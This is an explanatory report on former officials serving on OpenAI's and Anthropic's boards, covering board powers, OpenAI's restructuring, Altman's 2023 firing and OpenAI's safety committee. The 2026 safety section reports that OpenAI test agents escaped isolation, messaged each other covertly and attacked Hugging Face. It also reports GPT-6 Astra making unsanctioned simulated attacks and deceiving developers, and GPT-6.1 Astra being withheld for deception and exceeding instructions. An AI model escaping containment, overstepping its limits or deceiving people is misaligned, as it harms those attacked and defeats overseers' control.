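# Former government and national-security officials on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

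## Who the officials are and why companies want them

Since 2021 OpenAI and Anthropic have appointed former government officials to the bodies that oversee them. Both are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has included a former congressman, a former Treasury secretary, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency (NSA) and a researcher from the US government's AI testing centre. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a former White House deputy chief of staff as a director and has named other former officials to the trust that elects most of its board. Critics call this the revolving door, because people leave government for companies that the government regulates or buys from. How much an appointment matters depends largely on which position the person gets.

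### What each seat allows

A director is a voting member of a company's board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual work of a startup's board as hiring and firing senior managers, approving budgets and pay, and advising on long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. The board acts by vote, so no director can do any of this alone. Between meetings, the executives run the company and largely decide what information the board gets.

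OpenAI's directors used their strongest power in November 2023, when they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A lab's board has real legal authority, but that week OpenAI's board could do little with it without the staff's support.

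The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company. They elect a majority of its directors but have no vote on the budget or on products.

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. Fortune (2025) reported that he may attend all its board meetings and see the information the board gets about AI safety decisions. This access matters because he can take what he learns back to the nonprofit's board, where he has a vote.

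Unlike a director, who can vote to remove the chief executive, a paid adviser has no vote and no right to attend board meetings. The adviser works for the chief executive's organisation, which can ignore the advice or end the job. On 2 November 2026, for example, OpenAI named Dan Driscoll, the former secretary of the US Army, to the new role of senior counselor for national security modernization. He advises OpenAI's leaders and outside partners on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, especially among US allies, and helps OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need.

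Driscoll had left the Pentagon only in September, after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). In February, while he was still in office, OpenAI had agreed to deploy its models on the Defense Department's classified network. Fortune reported that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thought the new role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hire of former Pentagon official Dan Driscoll is part of 'trend'*).

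In government, Driscoll pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own. Two months after leaving, he joined OpenAI, which sells commercial software to the Pentagon. Federal ethics law bars a former official of his rank from lobbying his old department for at least a year. He may still explain to OpenAI's staff how the military thinks and what it wants, and his job description includes something close to that. Nothing in the public record suggests that he favoured OpenAI while in office. The more general worry is that officials who expect such offers may treat the companies likely to make them leniently.

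### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with one board. That board also controlled the for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019 to raise money for research. On 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI reorganised. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares at the closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation has special rights to appoint every Group director and to replace them at any time.

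A Foundation seat formally outranks a Group seat, but the same people fill most of the seats on both boards. All the Foundation's directors except Kolter joined the Group's board in October 2025, and OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would give up a Group vote within a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards "virtually identical" and said the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. This overlap makes it hard for the Foundation's board to check the Group's, since most of its directors would have to overrule themselves.

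Accounts of the legal terms also differ. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would have the sole power to appoint and remove directors of OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's original restructuring plan, reads the final terms as giving the Foundation the sole right to appoint directors but a non-exclusive right to remove them. If the campaign is right, someone else could also remove a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep.

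The boards have changed since then. Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, was still on Neowin's list of OpenAI directors in October 2025 and resigned three weeks later. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both of its boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted this as preparation for a stock market listing.

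Paul Christiano, the researcher from the government's testing centre, followed in September. The OpenAI Foundation made him a voting director and a non-voting observer at the Group, which fits the promise of a second director without a Group vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) overstates his role by saying he joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. If nobody else has left, eleven people now sit on the Foundation's board, and nine of them also vote at the Group.

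### The officials

The table lists the people this report covers. For those who have not left, the last column gives a month when public records show them in the role.

| Official | Last government post | Company | Body | Dates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Hurd | Member of Congress for Texas, to January 2021 | OpenAI | Nonprofit board | May 2021 to mid-2023 | Left |
| Larry Summers | Director of the National Economic Council, to 2010; earlier Treasury secretary | OpenAI | Nonprofit board, then both boards | November 2023 to November 2025 | Resigned |
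| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA and head of US Cyber Command, to February 2024 | OpenAI | Nonprofit board, then both boards | From June 2024 | Director (August 2026) |
| Paul Christiano | Senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a post he still held when appointed | OpenAI | Foundation board; non-voting observer at the Group | From September 2026 | Director (November 2026) |
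| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army, to September 2026 | OpenAI | None; adviser | From November 2026 | Counselor (November 2026) |
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff, to January 2021 | Anthropic | Board of directors | From February 2026 | Director (February 2026) |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign-policy adviser to Senator John McCain; earlier at the State Department and National Security Council | Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | From June 2025 | Trustee (June 2025) |
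| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Justice of the California Supreme Court, to 2021 | Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | From January 2026 | Trustee (January 2026) |

Other AI developers have also had former government officials on their boards. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, joined Meta's board in April 2025, left it that December and became the company's president and vice chairman a month later. Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary, joined the same board in 2020. Roger Ferguson, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2016.

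### Expertise, access or reassurance

Companies nearly always cite expertise as their reason for appointing these officials. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI said Nakasone would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors". He had relevant experience, having run both the NSA and Cyber Command. The Foundation cited Christiano's government work on evaluating frontier models and his earlier research at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

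If expertise is the real reason a company wants a former official, it should put him where his skills are useful and let him see the relevant information, and its practices should change in ways that outsiders can trace to him. It should also want him just as much after his party loses an election. Nakasone and Christiano both joined the committee that oversees safety and security, which supports the expertise explanation, though a committee seat is easy to give and outsiders rarely learn what happens there.

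Critics tend to suspect that companies hire former officials to gain access to government. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, takes this view in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), which describes the industry's aims as ranging "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". Lee, the American University professor, made a similar point about Driscoll in milder terms, saying that OpenAI sees hiring significant officials as an opportunity to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with government agencies.

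Rogelberg noted that OpenAI appointed Nakasone in June 2024 and became a partner of the defence company Anduril later that year. This sequence fits the idea that companies appoint former officials to gain access to government, but it is weak evidence for it. A company that has decided to enter the defence market will both hire people who know defence and sign defence contracts, even if neither causes the other. Better evidence would be records of meetings that the official arranged, contracts that went to the lab over a better bid, or a habit of hiring from whichever party holds power. The companies hired former Biden officials during a Trump presidency, which counts against such a habit, unless they want access to Congress or to the next administration.

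The remaining possibility is that companies make these appointments to reassure the public and regulators. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) attributed Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's wish to convince sceptics that it was doing enough to keep its models safe. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, noted that OpenAI had set up its safety committee after the departure of senior people who thought the company was neglecting safety. It saw the committee as an attempt to win back a wary public, and objected to the use of safety concerns to "ram through an appointment". When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it referred to commitments it had made in connection with the attorneys general's reviews.

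If this explanation is right, appointments should cluster after scandals or during negotiations with regulators, and the appointee should get a lot of publicity, have little power, and say reassuring things. Christiano's public statements have not been reassuring. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining. Two months later he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A company that wanted only reassurance could have chosen someone less critical. But a known critic might reassure regulators more than a friend would, so the appointment alone can't settle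 whether OpenAI chose him for that reason. His influence on OpenAI's decisions would be better evidence.

All of these explanations can apply to one person. Nakasone knew cyber defence, knew the Pentagon and was good for publicity. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much each reason contributed than to pick one, and economists have some measurements for at least one of them, access.

### What research on connected boards finds

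Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009), in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, used directors' political backgrounds to sort large US companies in the S&P 500 into those with Republican connections and those with Democratic ones. When a company announced the nomination of a politically connected director, its shares rose by more than the wider market's movement explained. After the Republican victory in the 2000 presidential election, companies with Republican connections gained value and those with Democratic connections lost value.

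The election finding is the more telling of the two. A rise in share price on the day of a nomination could mean that investors admire the new director's judgement. But George W. Bush's win did not change any director's judgement, so the change in company value after the election appears to reflect the value of access, or at least of what investors believed was access.

In *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (2013), the same economists studied how companies' government contracts changed after the 1994 midterm election, in which Republicans took both houses of Congress from the Democrats. Companies with boards connected to the Republicans were more likely to see a large increase in contracts, while those with boards connected to the Democrats were more likely to see a large decrease. The pattern held after the economists controlled for industry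 and several company characteristics.

Research on lobbyists separates knowledge from contacts more clearly. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyist generated fell immediately by 24% and did not recover. The lobbyist still knew how a bill becomes law and had lost only the contact. But about three quarters of the revenue remained, so clients were paying for much more than contacts in that one office.

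These results may not apply directly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company had listed shares when it made the appointments in the table, so investors' reactions can't be measured from a share price. Eight people at two companies are also too few for the statistical methods used on a 500-company index. And the elections studied took place in 1994 and 2000, when the companies mostly wanted ordinary things from government, such as contracts and favourable rules. Frontier labs want those too, but the government also tests their models for dangerous capabilities, and in that work officials' technical knowledge may matter more than their contacts.

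The labs' legal form also matters because the studies measure value to shareholders, while a public benefit corporation has a second purpose that share prices don't capture. Under the terms Jennings announced, OpenAI's Group directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. A director who delayed a dangerous model might therefore lower the company's value while still fulfilling his duties. Dina reported that OpenAI is considering a listing as early as 2027. That would remove one of these obstacles, because economists could then track its share price on the day it appoints another general.

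## Will Hurd and Larry Summers at OpenAI, 2021 to 2025

OpenAI announced on 3 May 2021 that Will Hurd was joining its board. Hurd had studied computer science at Texas A&M University and worked undercover for the CIA before he represented a Texas district in the House, as a Republican, from 2015 to 2021. He chaired a House subcommittee on information technology and, according to Nextgov's *GOP presidential hopeful Hurd campaigns on AI policy* (2023), co-sponsored the law that created the federal Technology Modernization Fund.

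Few members of Congress had paid as much attention to AI as Hurd, but his 2023 presidential campaign overstated his record. It credited him with the first AI hearing in Congress and the first national AI strategy. Axios' *First AI plan in Republican primary* noted that he chaired the first AI hearing in the House, in 2018, but that the Senate had held one in 2016. The strategy was a nonbinding congressional resolution.

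OpenAI (2021) said it appointed Hurd because its goal of building AI that benefits everyone required expertise in public policy as well as technology, and Altman praised him for understanding both. The company did not mention that the two men were friends, which Hurd later said in Harvard Political Review's *National Cybersecurity, AI, and Congress*. Hurd's expertise was real, but a board's most important job is to judge the chief executive, and that may be harder for a friend.

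Access to government explains Hurd's appointment less well. In May 2021 Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress, and Hurd was a Republican out of office who had fallen out with Trump's wing of the party. OpenAI had little to sell to the government at the time. Hurd remembers that people asked him what OpenAI was and found its goal ridiculous.

### The briefing and the permit

Hurd left the board in mid-2023 to run for president. The Hill's *Hurd says he was 'freaked out' by briefing while on OpenAI board* dates his exit to June, while Axios dates it to July. He gave his fullest account of his time there in *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, a January 2024 article for Politico Magazine.

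The article starts with a briefing on the system that became GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. Hurd wrote that he was "freaked out" by the briefing, a reaction he had had to only one other in more than two decades of national security work. He saw GPT-4 as a first step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. He argued that AGI could help with climate change and medicine, but that without checks its consequences could be as "impactful and irreversible as those of nuclear war". Altman's firing and return two months before the article had shown how few people controlled the technology, and Hurd did not want its governance left to their whims.

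This argument rests on one experienced man's alarm. The Hill's account of the article gives no detail of what GPT-4 did in the briefing, so readers can't judge whether they would have been alarmed too. Being impressed by a model also doesn't show that later ones will be uncontrollable. But the story does show that a director with no commercial reason to exaggerate, and with practice at hearing bad news, came out of an OpenAI briefing wanting the government involved.

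The first of Hurd's three proposals was that existing law should apply to AI, with no special exemption for developers. For instance, if a bank's model rejected loan applicants because of their race, fair-lending law would apply as it does to a loan officer. He told Harvard Political Review that the United States had twice made the opposite choice, when it exempted software from product liability and when it shielded social media companies from responsibility for what their users post. Existing law is much less help with loss of control, the danger that frightened him, because it contains little about how developers should test models for it.

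Hurd also wanted developers to pay the creators whose work they use to train AI systems, according to The Hill. His campaign plan, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, had tied payment to the use of people's creations in AI-generated content. The version The Hill reported is broader, because a model may train on a novel without ever producing anything that resembles it.

Hurd's third proposal was to make developers apply to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, for a permit before releasing a powerful system. He wrote that companies need permits for nuclear plants and even parking lots, and that they should need them for powerful AI models too. He had made the same comparison in his September 2023 campaign plan, before the November crisis. The article added NIST's role and the requirement that the standards be "agreed upon".

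In the Harvard Political Review interview, Hurd leaned towards a light permit process, closer to the few signatures a parking lot can require than to the years of safety review a nuclear plant can take. He said the process should be quick and should start when a developer wants to introduce a system into society, not during training and development. That timing would suit a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but it fits Hurd's own nuclear comparison badly, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could lose control of it, before anyone applied for a permit. NIST, which writes standards and measures things, also has no power to license products. Congress would have to pass a law before NIST could refuse anyone a permit.

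The proposal was consistent with the position of Hurd's former company. Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency in May 2023, while Hurd was still a director. Critics often argue that licensing favours large developers such as OpenAI, which can afford the paperwork.

Hurd's campaign plan called for the permit but also for faster adoption of AI. He described a technology "Cold War with China" and wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly, the border patrol to use it along every mile of the border, and the government to restrict exports of sensitive AI technology. A quick permit at the moment of release roughly fits his two aims of moving fast and checking models first. Axios called the plan the first on AI from any candidate in the Republican primary, and noted that Hurd had not topped 1% in national polls.

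### What the board knew during Hurd's term

Hurd calls the people at OpenAI thoughtful and smart. Other directors from the same years say the board often did not know what the company was doing.

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reproduces OpenAI's tax filing for 2021, which lists ten directors over the course of the year. Three of them ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders included Hurd; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Shivon Zilis, who worked with Elon Musk.

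OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while all four were on the board. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had no advance notice. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She repeated the claim under oath two years later, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman came to trial. In a video deposition, the Daily Journal reported, she said she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things". Zilis testified that the board had voiced extreme concern about the release, according to Khaleej Times (2026). Zilis's close personal ties to Musk are a reason for caution about her testimony, but it agrees with that of Toner, who has no such ties.

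The silence could have an innocent explanation. Developers had been able to use the model behind ChatGPT for months, and hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the chatbot to attract much attention. Managers might reasonably have thought that a small release did not need the board's involvement.

That explanation doesn't cover Toner's allegation, reported by Fortune, that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes one such case. In the winter of 2022, when Hurd and Toner were both directors, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one.

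Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI from August 2022, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he contacted a director because he was worried by what the model could do. He learned that the director had not tried it.

Hurd and Toner can both be right, because directors can see an astonishing demonstration and talk at length with managers about AGI without learning which safety checks a particular release has passed. Hurd learned from his briefing what GPT-4 could do, but he would have needed the safety committee's records, or someone on its staff willing to talk to him, to find out whether the committee had approved it. McCauley made the general point in her own deposition. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had joined in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the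 company's leaders to keep the board informed. By the end, she testified, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Hurd's expertise does not seem to have helped with this. Nothing public shows him asking for the safety records or objecting to the ChatGPT launch, though board discussions are private and he may have done both. His recollections are also imprecise. In the Harvard Political Review interview, he dates his arrival on the board to November 2022, a year and a half after he joined.

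### How Summers got his seat

By November 2023 Hurd, Zilis and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had left and nobody had replaced them, so the board had six directors. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, voted to fire Altman on 17 November. Those four would still have been a majority of seven if only Hurd had stayed, but they would have needed a fifth vote if all three former directors had stayed.

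Hurd took some part in what followed. Writing to staff after the crisis, Altman thanked Hurd, Summers, the Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, for putting "their lives on hold" to support OpenAI's mission, but he did not say what each had done.

The deal that brought Altman back created a three-person board, with Taylor as chair, Summers, and D'Angelo from the old board. Summers, the former Treasury secretary, already had ties to Silicon Valley, although Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Jumps to Center of AI Stage With OpenAI Board Seat* (2023) called him a name "not often associated with Silicon Valley". The Hill's *Larry Summers pulled into OpenAI drama as new board member* listed his board seats at the payments company Block and the software company Skillsoft, and his 2011 appointment as an adviser to the venture capital firm Andreessen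 Horowitz.

In text messages from 21 November 2023 that came out at the trial, GeekWire reported, Altman proposed the three names to executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. He would be chief executive but not sit on the board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers smart "but so mercurial" and thought him too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the situation. He called the arrangement "bullshit" but wanted to save the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked whether he could phone Summers that night.

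So Altman accepted Summers as a worthwhile concession. The departing directors' reasons for accepting him are less clear, because the messages record only the other side of the negotiations, but the terms offer some clues. Altman lost his board seat for the time being, D'Angelo kept his, and the new board would commission an investigation. Summers worked for neither OpenAI nor Microsoft, and he had a long-standing reputation for telling powerful people they were wrong. Microsoft's president considered him unpredictable, which may have appealed to directors who wanted someone to stand up to Altman.

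None of this looks like a search for expertise. Taylor told staff that he wanted a board with experience in technology, safety and policy, and Summers could supply the policy experience. But the new board had no safety researcher. A lawyer for Musk asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a safety background. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience had concerned her.

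Musk's lawyers used the messages to argue that Microsoft had influenced a nonprofit board on which it had no seat. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them, according to GeekWire.

### The WilmerHale inquiry

Within weeks, Summers took on his most consequential task, when he and Taylor formed the committee that oversaw the investigation into the firing. They interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board.

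OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the board's public statement, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", accurately described the board's reasons. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

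A board may dismiss a chief executive for many reasons that do not oblige it to, so the finding that OpenAI's board didn't have to fire Altman is compatible with almost any view of how honest he had been. OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders cannot see what the lawyers learned about particular incidents, such as the three GPT-4 enhancements.

The committee was not neutral either. Both members owed their seats to the deal that reinstated Altman, and concluding that he should go would have meant undoing it. However, WilmerHale had a reputation to protect, and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was on the board that now expressed full confidence in him. He had heard both sides as a director, and his agreement is probably the best evidence in the committee's favour.

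Testimony in 2026 made the old board's distrust of Altman look more reasonable. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said under oath that she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board can't accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. He was Musk's paid expert and was answering questions that assumed Musk's version of the facts, so his testimony about directors' duties isn't evidence of what Altman did.

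OpenAI won the case. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the outcome does not establish whose account of the board is accurate.

At the end of the inquiry, the board on which Summers sat adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and set up more committees, including one on mission and strategy. It also added three directors and gave Altman his seat back. The hotline addressed a weakness of the old arrangement by giving employees a way to report problems without going through the executives.

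### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley published their wider argument in The Economist in May 2024, two days before Toner's podcast appearance, as Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* noted. They wrote that they had learned from experience that a company cannot reliably govern itself under pressure to make a profit, and that governments therefore have to regulate AI.

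Summers and Taylor replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the former directors' claims about OpenAI, pointed to the WilmerHale findings, and said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman highly forthcoming. PYMNTS reported that Taylor had already given the podcast a similar reply, stressing that the old board's decision had not been based on concerns about product safety or security.

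The two sides agree on that point more than they seem to. Toner had told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the firing was about trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). No alarming new model prompted the firing. Her complaint was that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including what he said about safety processes. The board could have distrusted his account of safety without firing him over safety, and Taylor's reply addressed only the reason for the firing.

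Their personal testimony is also hard to compare because it covers different periods. Summers and Taylor were describing the six months after Altman survived a dismissal for lack of candour, and he was under investigation for most of the first four. Toner and McCauley were describing earlier years, when nobody was checking on him. Altman may have changed, or he may have been careful, so six good months can't show that the earlier years were fine. They also don't rebut the main argument of the Economist article, that the public should not have to depend on whether a particular chief executive is forthcoming.

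Hurd had reached much the same conclusion in January, when he called for permits and warned against leaving AI to a few people. Hurd was friendly to Altman, and the other two former directors had lost their seats for firing him, but all three wanted the government to do part of the board's job.

### Summers on AI and work

Summers's best-known remarks about AI concern jobs. In April 2023, seven months before he joined the board, he wrote that ChatGPT was "coming for the cognitive class", a line that Confino (2023) put in the headline of Fortune's story on his appointment. In a hospital, for example, he expected AI to take over doctors' work of hearing symptoms and making diagnoses before it changed nurses' work of helping patients out of bed. Earlier automation had mostly affected factory and clerical workers, but Summers expected AI to affect people like himself first.

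In 2024, as a director, Summers went further and said that AI might eventually replace almost all forms of human labour, but he still did not expect a productivity miracle soon. These views are consistent if companies need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, as they did with electricity. They are an economist's views about what happens to people's jobs when AI works as intended, which is a different danger from the one Hurd raised.

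Summers resigned from OpenAI's board on 19 November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His departure left Paul Nakasone as the only director who had held a senior post in government.

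## Paul Nakasone and Paul Christiano on OpenAI's safety committee

Nakasone joined OpenAI's board on 13 June 2024. He can act on safety there mainly through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which the board had created sixteen days earlier.

The committee began with little independence. OpenAI named four directors to it: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony general counsel (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review the company he ran, and would then consider the recommendations as a director.

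In September 2024, Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee, TIME reported, and Zico Kolter, who had joined the board in August, became its chair. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone stayed. Under the new rules in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. It held this power "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could stop a release that the rest of the board wanted.

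OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 were firmer. Under the terms listed in Not For Private Gain (2026), the SSC became a committee of the nonprofit, with a contractual right to approve or refuse the for-profit's actions on safety and security. It may require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But OpenAI would now have to break its agreements with two states to remove those powers.

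Outsiders don't know how far the approval right extends, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security. Releasing a model presumably counts, but it is unclear whether restarting a risky internal test does.

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. But in May 2026 he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back. This testimony is the best evidence that the committee does real work, although he did not say whether the delays lasted days or months.

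### What the committee did in 2026

The year's most serious known safety failure at OpenAI happened before any release. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

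OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests could continue. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. If it did not, it had the same problem as the board in Hurd's time, which had plenty of authority but depended on managers for information. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".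 After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

The next decision was whether to release GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI rated it in *Path to Astra* as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began a phased release two days later, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

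The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. It presumably allowed Astra's release, but there seems to be no public account of what it asked for first. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked about his view of them.

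Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the released model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For instance, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Astra had these tendencies and still met whatever standard the committee applied.

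Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was planned for October. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

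Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but thought it "negligent and naive" to let any private company decide whether its own model is safe enough. He treats the decision as the company's and doesn't mention the committee. The committee may have refused the model, or executives may have dropped it first because they expected a refusal or disliked the results. A refusal by the committee would be a little closer to the outside check Jackson wants, since its members owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission and not to shareholders, but it would still be far from a regulator's refusal.

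### Why OpenAI chose Nakasone

OpenAI chose Paul Nakasone, a four-star general, to help with security, not to judge whether a chatbot is deceptive. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2024) listed three things to protect: the supercomputers on which it trains models, the data customers entrust to it, and its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without paying for the training and without OpenAI's restrictions on its use. OpenAI also hoped Nakasone would help it learn how AI can detect and respond to cyberattacks, which often hit hospitals, schools and banks.

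Nakasone's career fits this job well. He helped create US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and led it longer than anyone else. President Trump chose him in 2018 to run both Cyber Command and the NSA, and he kept both posts under President Biden, as ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board* noted. His service under presidents of both parties also made him useful to OpenAI, which did not know who would win the November 2024 election.

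Senator Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the appointment a "huge get". He told Axios that nobody in the security community was more respected, and praised Nakasone's knowledge of election security and his "very realistic eye" about China. Warner's committee oversees the NSA, so he had watched Nakasone's work more closely than most people. But his praise was for Nakasone's competence and standing, which few critics disputed.

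### Snowden's charge

Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, disputed OpenAI's motive for appointing Nakasone. In a post the day after the announcement, he told people never to trust OpenAI, said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director on its board*).

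Snowden evidently meant surveillance, though he did not spell this out. People tell ChatGPT about their health, their work and their marriages, and an intelligence agency could learn a great deal from those conversations. Nakasone's record gives some grounds for unease. In a letter that became public in January 2024, he confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that the NSA bought records of some Americans' internet traffic from commercial sellers, which let the agency obtain them without a warrant.

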